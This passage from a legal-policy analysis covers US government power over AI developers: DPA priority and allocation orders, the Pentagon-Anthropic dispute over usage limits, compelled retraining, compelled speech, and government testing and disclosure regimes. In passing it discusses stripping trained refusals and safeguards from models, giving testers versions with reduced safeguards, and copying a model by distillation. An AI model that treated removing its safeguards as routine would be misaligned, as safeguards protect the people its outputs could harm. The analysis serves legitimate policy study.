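If the developer rents its chips from a cloud company, the developer must attach the Pentagon's rating to its order for the capacity. The cloud company's other customers might then lose service because of a military programme.

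Section 4557 shields the developer from claims by customers who lose capacity, and the government probably owes those customers nothing either. In 1918 the government took a steel company's entire output for the year, which prevented the company from filling a profitable contract with a dealer, Omnia. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated Omnia's contract without taking it, and so owed no compensation. The Pentagon does, however, pay the developer the normal price for the chips it uses.

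The rules for allocation are in a separate subpart of eCFR's *Part 700—Defense Priorities and Allocations System*. An allocation order can take three forms. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. A directive requires it to do or stop doing something, such as using its chips for a particular purpose. An allotment caps the amount that may go to a given use.

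Commerce's stated policy is to use allocation only when priority orders would not secure enough supply or would badly disrupt the civilian economy, and it requires the burden to be spread fairly among suppliers. If four developers each had the same 100,000 chips and the same commitments, an equal split of the Pentagon's 30,000 would take 7,500 from each, which all four could supply from free capacity. But a large set-aside aimed at one company would hurt its customers far more than the original rated order did.

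| Invented order | Chips taken from this developer | Taken from customers | Share of commitments lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated order for 30,000 chips | 30,000 | 10,000 | 12.5% |
| Same need, split among four equal developers | 7,500 | 0 | 0% |
| Set-aside of half this developer's chips | 50,000 | 30,000 | 37.5% |

An allocation order could also govern the chips that the Pentagon does not want. After a rated order for 30,000 chips, the developer can use the other 70,000 as it likes. An allocation order could forbid it to use them for generating videos, or cap consumer chatbots at 20,000 chips so that hospitals and banks kept their service. If the government applied such limits across the industry, it would be close to controlling the general distribution of computing power, and the president would then have to make the scarcity finding.

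### An existing model without its usage policy

The February dispute was about Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, not capacity, so none of this would have settled it. If the government demanded the same model without those limits, its authority under section 4511(a) would depend partly on whether a usage policy is a term of sale or part of what the developer sells.

The government would say that the policy is a term of sale. As Rozenshtein sets out the argument, Claude has the same weights and abilities with or without the policy, so the order would not require Anthropic to build a new product. The government could add that the DPA routinely interferes with contract terms, since every priority order can override a delivery date that a company has promised to another customer.

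Anthropic would reply that its limits are part of the service and that it sells Claude to nobody without them. It could remove them by deleting a paragraph, but the result would not necessarily be the same product. A home insurer could just as easily delete the flood exclusion from its policy, but it would then be selling flood insurance and carrying a risk it had chosen not to take. Anthropic has a similar worry about autonomous weapons, because it considers its models too unreliable for them.

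Under the ordinary rules for rated orders, Anthropic could refuse whether the limits are part of the service or terms of sale. In the first case, the Pentagon is ordering a service that the company does not perform, and in the second, it is refusing to meet the company's regularly established terms. Federal purchasing rules give the second argument some support, because they have long directed agencies to buy commercial software under the licence its maker offers the public, provided that the licence is lawful and meets the government's needs.

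Anthropic's position would be weaker if it had often waived its usage limits for other customers. If a developer had sold unrestricted access to one intelligence agency, it would struggle to argue that it never performed the service, and refusing the Pentagon might count as discrimination among customers. A company that hopes to rely on its usage policy therefore has a legal reason to apply it consistently.

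The government could overcome both grounds for refusal if Commerce directed Anthropic to accept. A court would then have to decide whether the Act allows this. Baker reports that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have read the Act broadly, as a power to make companies accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily supply. He thinks Congress would have had to state such a power clearly and did not. The ventilator order is the best precedent for the broad reading, but it is poor evidence of what the law permits because the company cooperated and did not contest it.

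The forced-contract power is also weak here because the president may use it to assure priority, and no customer had priority over the Pentagon in February. Anthropic would have had almost no argument against an order for Claude on the usual terms, but such an order would have given the Pentagon nothing it didn't already have.

The allocation clause gives the government stronger wording. The government could argue that it was allocating Claude's services to the military "upon such conditions" as the president thought necessary, and that one condition was the removal of the two limits. The clause does not specify who must meet the conditions. In ordinary rationing they fall mainly on the user. For example, a manufacturer may get copper on condition that it makes shell casings and not kettles. It is less natural to read the clause as allowing a condition that removes the supplier's own terms,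 though the wording can support that reading.

An order against a single company would also fit badly with Commerce's policy of spreading the burden among suppliers. Commerce could change that policy, but a sudden change made to win one contract dispute would give the company another ground for challenging the order.

Bullock thinks neither side has a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favours the government, while the major questions doctrine favours Anthropic. Anthropic seems to have the better argument on the priority and forced-contract powers. Allocation is a closer question, because its wording is broader but the government has no precedent for using it to rewrite a supplier's limits on its customers. Much would depend on whether judges saw the order as an economic measure, where Congress has given the president wide discretion, or as an attempt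 to win a negotiation.

### Expiry and renewal

As of 5 December 2026, section 4511(a) is in force but will expire on 11 December. Congress had set it to expire on 30 September, but section 2004 of a stopgap funding bill extended it (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). Trump signed the bill on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

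The Defense Production Act has been extended for short periods before, and has even lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950. It also records two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025.

Government funding expires on the same day as the DPA. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reports that Senator Mike Rounds says he expects another stopgap lasting until February or March, and that the White House has reportedly suggested 31 March. A new stopgap would keep the DPA in force only if it also extended the Act, as the September law did.

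A lapse in the DPA would mainly remove the general allocation power and the power to issue most priority orders for civilian emergencies. Existing DPA contracts would continue, and section 4557 has no expiry date, so a company that had obeyed an order would keep its protection from customers' claims. The military could still use the priority power in the Selective Service Act, which under the Code of Federal Regulations is already a source of Commerce Department orders alongside the DPA.

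The administration has reasons to want the DPA renewed that have little to do with AI. Its recent DPA announcements mostly concern energy subsidies. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) traces the money to a $1 billion fund from 2025 and lists projects such as a gas pipeline to New York, which received $42 million in October. The Defense Department has asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for the 2027 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service.

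In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that Hegseth would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" on the Act if he turned it against American companies. The consensus has so far held in the House, where the Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 on 15 April for a bill to renew the Act until September 2031. In the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Warren Davidson, proposed in June to attach it to the annual defence bill. The renewal bill had no Senate companion by August.

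The committee was less united about Anthropic. In March, Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, offered an amendment to stop agencies from retaliating against developers of "high-risk technologies", according to his office's *Silicon Valley Legislator Previews Congressional Action in Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute* (2026). It would have barred agencies from blacklisting firms that refused to deploy such products in certain harmful situations. The amendment failed, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). A separate bill, listed in PolicySoup's *H.R. 8053 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026), would create a subcommittee on emerging technology within the committee that coordinates use of the Act, but would not settle what the government may demand.

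The renewal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), does not mention AI in its changes to Title I, but several of those changes would affect AI developers. The bill would raise the maximum fine to $100,000 and require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency for some orders. The Congressional Research Service reads that requirement as a limit on Title I generally, but the bill places it in the subsection on controlling the civilian market, so an order to a single developer might not be subject to it.

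The bill could also make it easier to force a contract on an AI developer. It would let agency heads "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies, and the president can already add AI to that category. A developer in Anthropic's position would rely on the grounds for refusal in the regulations on rated orders. If courts accepted that an agency could waive these regulations, the developer would lose its best defence under the rules and would have to argue that the statute itself does not permit the order.

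## Orders to change a product: retraining models and writing new software

Ordering a developer to sell the government an existing model is compelled supply, as it would be if the Pentagon ordered Anthropic to provide time on its servers. If the Pentagon instead ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to pick targets without human approval, that would be compelled alteration, because Anthropic would have to make something it has chosen not to make.

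A developer can limit what a model does by writing limits into the contract, building software around the model that blocks certain requests, or training the limits into the model itself. Removing a contract clause or switching off a filter doesn't require retraining the model, but removing a trained refusal usually does. Anthropic trains many of Claude's limits into the model using Constitutional AI, a method in which the model evaluates and revises its own answers against a written set of principles called a constitution.

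*The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, by the lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), argues that removing such training produces "a fundamentally different system" that behaves unpredictably where mistakes are most dangerous. This may not hold for every refusal. Anthropic had already trained Claude Gov, a version for national security customers that refuses less, and was willing to sell it. But the argument supports the legal claim that a retrained model is a new product.

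How easily a government can remove a developer's limits therefore depends partly on whether they are written into a contract or built into the product. Lee and colleagues report that OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, and that OpenAI relied on technical safeguards, whereas Anthropic had sought contractual prohibitions. The Pentagon could not remove a safeguard trained into a model just by signing a new contract.

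### Retraining under the Defense Production Act

The government's best textual argument starts with the DPA's definition of "services", which includes effort needed to develop a "critical technology item". If the president designated frontier models as a critical technology, retraining Claude would be a service, which the allocation clause covers. Rozenshtein sets out the definitional part of this argument but doubts that courts would accept it.

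Even if retraining counts as a service under the definition, the president may not have the power to make a company perform it. Allocating something normally means dividing it among users, and a retrained Claude does not yet exist to be divided. The forced-contract power covers any company "capable" of the work, which Anthropic plainly is, but it is still tied to putting that work ahead of other customers' orders.

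The rule that lets companies refuse rated orders for items they do not supply would help Anthropic more here than in a dispute over contract terms, because the Pentagon could hardly describe a retrained model as the same product on different terms. If the Commerce Department overrode the refusal, Anthropic would argue that the order needed clear authority from Congress. It could cite section 4882, the wartime seizure power, which expressly covers products that a manufacturer could make but usually does not, as evidence that Congress can write such a power explicitly. The government would reply that the word "capable" in the DPA grants the same power, and would cite the ventilator order of 2020. But General Motors was willing to fill that order, and the government did not ask it to remove a safety feature from its cars.

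Anthropic has the stronger argument, though no court has considered it. Even a valid order would be hard to enforce, because a judge would struggle to tell whether a developer had done all it could to remove a model's refusal. Compliance with an order for steel is easier to check, since an inspector can weigh the delivery.

### The iPhone cases of 2015 and 2016

The closest American precedents are two attempts by the government to make Apple unlock iPhones. Both relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to exercise their jurisdiction. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court had used the Act to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The company already used the same kind of recording device for its own purposes.

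In October 2015, prosecutors in Brooklyn asked a magistrate judge, James Orenstein, to make Apple bypass the lock on a drug suspect's phone. The phone ran an old operating system, so Apple could extract the data without writing new software, and it had done so for investigators dozens of times. Orenstein still refused in February 2016. A 1994 law made telephone carriers build networks the police could tap, but Congress had exempted information services and had never extended the duty to companies like Apple. Orenstein concluded that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". Prosecutors asked a higher judge to overrule him, then dropped the request in April when somebody gave them the passcode.

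The second case followed an attack in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, in which two attackers killed 14 people. The FBI recovered a locked iPhone that one of them had used for work. If the phone's auto-erase setting was on, ten wrong passcode guesses would destroy the data. On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable this feature and let the FBI try passcodes by computer. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It refused, arguing that the Act gave the court no such power and that forcing it to write code was compelled speech.

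On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government asked to postpone it because an outside party had shown the FBI another way into the phone. A week later the FBI had the data, and the government asked the court to withdraw the order. No higher court decided whether Apple had to write the software.

The government would have a stronger legal case under the DPA. Rozenshtein explains that the All Writs Act only fills gaps in court procedure, whereas the DPA expressly empowers the government to compel companies. Orenstein could say that Congress had given the government no authority to make Apple help, but a judge in an AI case would have to decide the narrower question of whether the authority Congress granted extends to redesigning a product. The DPA is also quicker for the government, because a company that receives an order must obey or risk prosecution unless a judge intervenes, whereas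 the FBI had to persuade a judge before Apple was obliged to do anything.

In other respects, an AI developer's position would be stronger than Apple's. The San Bernardino order concerned one phone, and its owner, the attacker's employer, had consented to the search. The Pentagon could use a retrained model in any number of operations, and Anthropic would have no say in them.

### Britain's technical capability notices

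Britain has a statute written to make companies change their products, something the FBI lacked in 2016. Section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets the home secretary give a telecommunications or postal operator a "technical capability notice", which requires it to build or keep the ability to help with warrants and other surveillance authorisations. The notice can require the operator to remove "electronic protection", such as encryption, that it has applied to communications or data. It can also apply to companies and actions outside the United Kingdom.

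The home secretary must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, a judicial commissioner must approve it, and it must allow a reasonable time for the work. The DPA requires no comparable advance approval. Even with a notice, the authorities need a separate authorisation to read a user's data.

The best-known notice concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts a user's iCloud backups with keys Apple does not hold. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the home secretary had served a notice on Apple in January. According to Computer Weekly, the notice required Apple to be able to provide targeted access but did not allow bulk surveillance. Apple withdrew the feature for British users in February. It could not legally confirm that a notice was the reason, but The Record quotes Apple's statement that it had "never built a backdoor or master key" and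 never would.

Apple also brought a claim before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the three judges now in charge of the litigation, describe what happened next. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door to Americans' data. By October the Financial Times was reporting a new order, which applied only to British users, according to the digital rights group EFF (2025). That month the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple filed a second in July 2026.

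The government fought throughout to keep the notice secret. Two members of Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice-president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the matter with Congress. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected the government's refusal to confirm or deny that the notice existed, and stated that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". Martin (2026) notes in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the judges did not decide whether the notice is lawful. They expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

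A government spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home or car and that "the online world is no different". But a change to an encryption system affects everyone who uses it, unlike a search warrant for a single house. The civil liberties group Liberty (2026) warns that a back door would endanger users' bank details and health records. The government replies that the notice merely preserves an ability Apple has long had. That is true of ordinary iCloud backups but not of backups that used the withdrawn feature.

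Apple avoided building the access by withdrawing a feature in one country. An American AI developer would find it harder to escape a DPA order by leaving the American market. A technical capability notice could not make a developer train a model for warfare, because every obligation in it has to serve surveillance authorisations. It might, however, make a chatbot company keep its users' conversations readable, if the company counts as a telecommunications operator.

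### The argument that training is speech

Even if the DPA authorised forced retraining, the First Amendment might forbid it. The argument is that a developer's training choices are editorial, like a newspaper's decisions about what to print, and that the Constitution protects editorial choices. If both premises are true, an order to retrain a model compels the developer to express values it rejects.

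**Are training choices editorial?** In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, Özden (2026) argues that Anthropic expresses itself at two stages of its work. Staff write a constitution of about 30,000 words that sets out the company's moral commitments. Researchers then decide how to train the model on it, including whether the model refuses too much and when to stop before it becomes preachy. Özden, a law student when the essay appeared, compares the result to the work of the web designer in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). The Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make her create wedding websites for same-sex couples.

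Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, accept that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss. But they think it does not protect model weights, because nobody can read weights as a message and they serve to instruct a machine. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, to which a federal appeals court declined to extend protection in 1999. The court later withdrew that opinion, so it is not binding precedent.

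Özden answers that a wedding website is also code, and that a message does not lose protection because of the format that stores it. This argument is persuasive for a refusal that Anthropic deliberately trained into its model and publicly defended, but less so for the many habits a model picks up without anyone choosing them. A court could also treat Anthropic's constitution as speech and the model as a product, much as a car maker may write freely about safety and still have to change its brakes. *303 Creative* does not settle whether a model is expressive, because both sides in that case had agreed that the websites were.

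The main authority on whether the Constitution protects such choices is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that restricted how large platforms moderate their users' posts. The Texas law barred platforms from removing or demoting a post because of its viewpoint. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws in their entirety. One appeals court blocked most of Florida's restrictions, while another upheld the Texas law, reasoning that content moderation is "not speech".

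The Supreme Court set aside both decisions because neither appeals court had examined everything the laws covered, from news feeds to direct messages. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, still explained how the First Amendment applies to the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube. She relied on cases in which the Court had let a newspaper refuse to print a politician's reply and let the organisers of a parade exclude a group. A platform that ranks, labels and removes posts under its own standards also creates an expressive product, even if it accepts nearly everything. Texas could not change that product simply because it wanted a different balance of opinions.

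Kagan did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without any standards of the platform's own. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024) therefore argues that the decision mainly protects the enforcement of content guidelines. Claude's constitution resembles such guidelines, which helps Anthropic. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wondered whether a platform still makes a human choice when it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide what is hateful. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three justices, would have required a company to show that it selects content, that it expresses some collective point, and that the law would affect its message. He also considered the majority's discussion of the feeds non-binding.

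*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), an older case that Kagan distinguished, could help the Pentagon more. The Court upheld a law that made universities admit military recruiters to their law schools or lose federal money. The schools objected to the armed forces' exclusion of gay people, but the Court found that they "are not speaking when they host interviews". Kagan added that the answer would have been different if the law had affected what happened in class. On that reasoning, the Pentagon seems to have a stronger case for ordering changes to a model that sorts satellite images on a classified network than to one that explains the law of war to officers, which is closer to teaching.

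The free speech group FIRE and four other organisations argue that forced retraining makes the developer speak. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), filed in support of Anthropic's lawsuit, cites a 1943 ruling that schools could not make children salute the flag. The argument relies heavily on Claude's output after the change, but Özden points out that if the Pentagon took the retrained weights and ran the model itself, the output would arguably be the Pentagon's speech. Özden's own theory avoids this problem by treating the forced training as the violation, whoever later runs the model.

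A government lawyer would answer that the Pentagon wants a working tool and does not care what Anthropic believes. Courts are more lenient when a law's purpose has nothing to do with the message. For example, the Supreme Court let Congress make cable companies carry local television stations because the aim was to keep those stations in business. Hegseth's words would hurt this defence. FIRE quotes his complaint that Anthropic's stance was "fundamentally incompatible with American principles" and his wish for a "more patriotic" service.

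FIRE also cites *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) for the principle that national security does not lower the standard of review. The Court applied a demanding standard in that case but still ruled for the government, upholding a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to use international law. Anthropic could therefore persuade a court that training is speech and still lose if the judges accepted the military's account of what it needed.

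Free speech protection for training would also limit laws that many people might want. Özden imagines a company whose robot bodyguards kill innocent people, and a law that forbids anyone to train a civilian robot to kill. A court would have to apply its strictest test to that law. Without any protection, though, Congress could require every model to praise the president. Özden accepts the first problem to avoid the second, and notes that rules on safety reporting would be largely unaffected. Anthropic's lawsuit may not settle whether training is protected, because its main free speech claim is that the government retaliated against the company for its public statements.

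### Three possible orders

If the president ordered Anthropic to train out Claude's refusal to plan strikes without human approval, the company would have a strong free speech claim, because the order would target a position it has publicly defended. Officials could strengthen their case by specifying a result, such as software that identifies enemy vehicles with a given accuracy, and leaving the method to Anthropic. The company could then comply by building a specialised image-recognition model without a constitution like Claude's. Officials would also have to explain why they could not buy the software elsewhere. The FBI found another way into the San Bernardino phone, and the Pentagon has other AI suppliers, so an order would be easiest to justify if only one developer had the capability.

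An order to add a monitoring function raises different problems. The government might require a chatbot to report users who ask how to attack a power station. Anthropic would have a weaker speech claim, because a silent report to the police does not change what the chatbot tells its users. Its users would have a stronger claim if the function also flagged critics of the government. They could also invoke the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, because a company that searches private conversations on government orders acts as the government's agent. The 1994 wiretapping law bars law enforcement agencies from dictating the design of communications services, so a judge might doubt that Congress had allowed the same thing through the DPA.

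A separate military version would be the least disruptive of the three because it would leave the civilian Claude unchanged. Anthropic already makes Claude Gov, so it would have a harder time claiming that it does not make such versions. But Claude Gov's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to a company declaration quoted by FIRE, so a version for those uses would still be new. The speech claim might be stronger than for the ordinary model, because *303 Creative* concerned custom work rather than a standard product sold to everyone. A developer that has never made a government version could more easily refuse to start, so companies have a legal reason to hesitate before building one voluntarily.

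## Orders to disclose research to the government

American courts enforce government orders to disclose information about a product far more readily than orders to change the product, such as an order to retrain an AI model. Businesses routinely give officials tax records, accident reports and the results of drug trials.

### What each kind of disclosure reveals

A demand for disclosure could mean anything from a short notice to a complete copy of a model.

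| What the government receives | What it reveals | What a leak could do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that training is under way | The size and timing of the next model | Show rivals and investors the company's plans |
| Safety test results | What the model can do and where its safeguards fail | Give attackers a list of weaknesses to try |
| Access to query the model | How it responds to whatever officials ask | Help others copy some of its abilities |
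| Training methods | How to build the model and its successors | Spare a rival long and costly experiments |
| Model weights | The model itself | Let anyone with enough chips run it and strip out its safeguards |

Query access carries a risk even if the model stays on the developer's servers, because anyone who collects enough of its answers can use them to train a smaller model, a process called distillation. Trump's officials have complained that Chinese companies steal American technology this way, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A spy who took over a government tester's account could do the same, especially if the developer had lifted its usual limits on the number of queries.

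It is hard to say whether a company should fear losing its weights or its methods more. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they lose value as newer models overtake them. A training method is useless without chips and skilled staff, but it may improve several generations of models. A method is also easier to steal unnoticed, because a researcher can memorise it, whereas weights are very large files and a company can watch for them leaving its network.

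A government worried that an AI model could hack into networks mostly needs test results and query access to the model. Officials can check this by having the model attack a test network, without learning how the developer trained it. They would need a different reason to demand training methods, such as predicting what the next models will do or judging how soon a hostile state could build a similar model.

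### The information power in the Defense Production Act

Section 4555 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the DPA, entitles the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president can require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer or enforce the Act, which expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department uses this power to survey industries such as printed circuit boards, and companies that receive a survey must answer it.

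Before using the power, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and establish that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order compliance.

The section also has a confidentiality clause. If a company asks for confidential treatment, or the president considers the information confidential, officials may not publish or disclose it. An official who wilfully does so faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. But the president can lift the protection by determining that secrecy is "contrary to the interest of the national defense", and the clause does not require him to warn the company first.

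The DPA's information power, as worded, lasts for two years after the Act stops being in effect. If Congress let the Act lapse, the president could still ask AI companies questions during that time. But he would have less of the Act left to administer, so a company could argue that some of those questions no longer served a purpose.

### Biden's reporting order

President Biden used this power in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. It applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, public health or safety. Until the government settled on a fuller technical definition, the order relied on computing thresholds, the main one being 10²⁶ operations.

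The order required developers to report their current and planned training runs, who held the model weights, and how they protected the runs and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. They did not have to hand over the weights or a full account of their training methods, or let officials query the model.

Owners of large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, and the relation between the two thresholds is simple:

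$$\frac{10^{26}\ \text{operations}}{10^{20}\ \text{operations per second}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 11.6\ \text{days}$$

In practice, clusters run well below their maximum speed. At 40 per cent of that speed, a cluster at the threshold would need about a month to train a model large enough to report. The cluster rule therefore gave officials a way to notice a developer that could train such a model but had reported nothing.

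Enforcement began in January 2024. Boak (2024) noted in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies did not yet have a common standard for the tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule, which it never finalised. Each quarter, companies would have reported any training run above the threshold that they were conducting or planned to start within six months. They would have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. Commerce estimated that at most fifteen companies were above the thresholds at the time.

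Republican politicians and industry groups objected that Biden had turned a law about production into a means of regulating software. Ball and Frazier make a similar argument about later proposals for compulsory testing in *Kicking the Tires* (2026). They describe Title VII, which contains the information power, as a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials run the rest of the DPA. They think Congress meant the information power for finding weak points in supply chains. They conclude that forcing a company to disclose a model to the government does not fit neatly into any part of the DPA.

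The Biden administration could point to the words about industry studies. If the armed forces depend on AI, how much computing power American developers have and how well they protect it from theft are facts about the country's industrial base. Safety tests are harder to justify on this ground. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies "need to meet that bar". He was describing a product regulator's job, and critics could quote him. Still, the order did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model, so it was much milder than a licensing scheme.

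No court ruled on the question before President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025.

### Testing agreements and Executive Order 14409

The government kept one source of information that did not depend on the DPA. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let a body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) test their models. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the Trump administration renamed this body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renegotiated both agreements to reflect its own priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements on 5 May 2026.

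Under the new agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release. Developers may also give it versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers want these versions because a refusal can hide what a model can do, and an attacker may find a way around the refusal. These versions are also more dangerous than the public version if leaked or stolen. But because these are agreements, a developer can negotiate the security terms or decline to share a particular version.

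Ball and Frazier argued on the day of the announcement that voluntary testing could achieve most of what a compulsory scheme would. They suggested that laboratories might agree to tests two or three weeks before a general release, because none would want to be blamed for a wave of cyberattacks after skipping them. If the tests revealed a serious threat, the government could then use existing funds to help hospitals or local authorities prepare.

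Four weeks later, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models qualify.

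Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and use. The order disclaims any authority to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

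These conditions protect a developer less than they seem to, because the order, like most executive orders, creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer could sue over a leak only if the promises were in a signed contract. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises companies to examine the terms closely before they take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a collection of sensitive details about many models would be an attractive target for hackers. It also warns that companies may face more probing questions about a model's design and training data, so if a developer agrees to a test of its model, officials could ask about its research as well.

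### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The administration completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. At a meeting on 4 August, it showed a draft to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

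Most public information about the framework comes from people briefed on that meeting, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). They said it covers closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, if the models have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the government would store the models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and keep detailed logs of access. The mention of storage suggests that officials may sometimes hold a copy of a model rather than only send it questions, which would make a leak much more serious. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release instead of early versions, so the government would see less of the research behind them.

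The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, though officials told the companies they were considering extending it to them, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. The exclusion leaves a security gap because a developer cannot recall an open model once people have copied it, so only a review before release could keep a dangerous one from spreading.

The executive order allows officials to classify the benchmark and the threshold, but it does not classify the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. He had not done so by mid-October,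 according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026).

Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a hacking test would help developers train models for it and might teach attackers something. But De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that export rules on encryption and computing hardware have long used published thresholds while the government kept its assessment methods secret. A company could read the rule and know whether it applied. Publishing such thresholds would not help an attacker, and neither would publishing the yearly figures De Mooy proposes on how many models the government reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended.

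De Mooy notes that the government cannot make a company submit a model under the framework without invoking the DPA. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only", because the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market ten days after Trump signed the order.

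### Legal limits on compelled disclosure

If the government issued a subpoena under section 4555 instead of relying on agreements, a laboratory could invoke several legal protections. Most restrict how officials can ask for the information or what they can do with it afterwards, and few would let the laboratory refuse outright.

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches places only loose limits on written demands for business records. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier ruling on their pricing. Justice Jackson wrote that the agency must have authority for the inquiry, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. He thought an agency could check a company's conduct even out of "official curiosity". Under this test, a laboratory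 would usually do better to ask a judge to narrow a subpoena than to contest all of it.

Physical inspections need more justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a workplace if the owner refuses them entry. The Court exempts a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing and mining, but has never added AI development to them. Officials seeking to inspect a data centre's servers under the DPA would therefore probably need the company's consent or a warrant.

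Trade secret law matters most after the government has received the information. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the pesticide maker Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to get its products registered. The agency wanted to publish some of the data and use some to assess rivals' products. The Supreme Court's ruling depended on when Monsanto had submitted each set. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed protection for data that a company marked as trade secrets, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking that required compensation. From 1978 the law set out how the agency could use the data, and Monsanto accepted those terms in return for permission to sell, so uses within those terms were not a taking.

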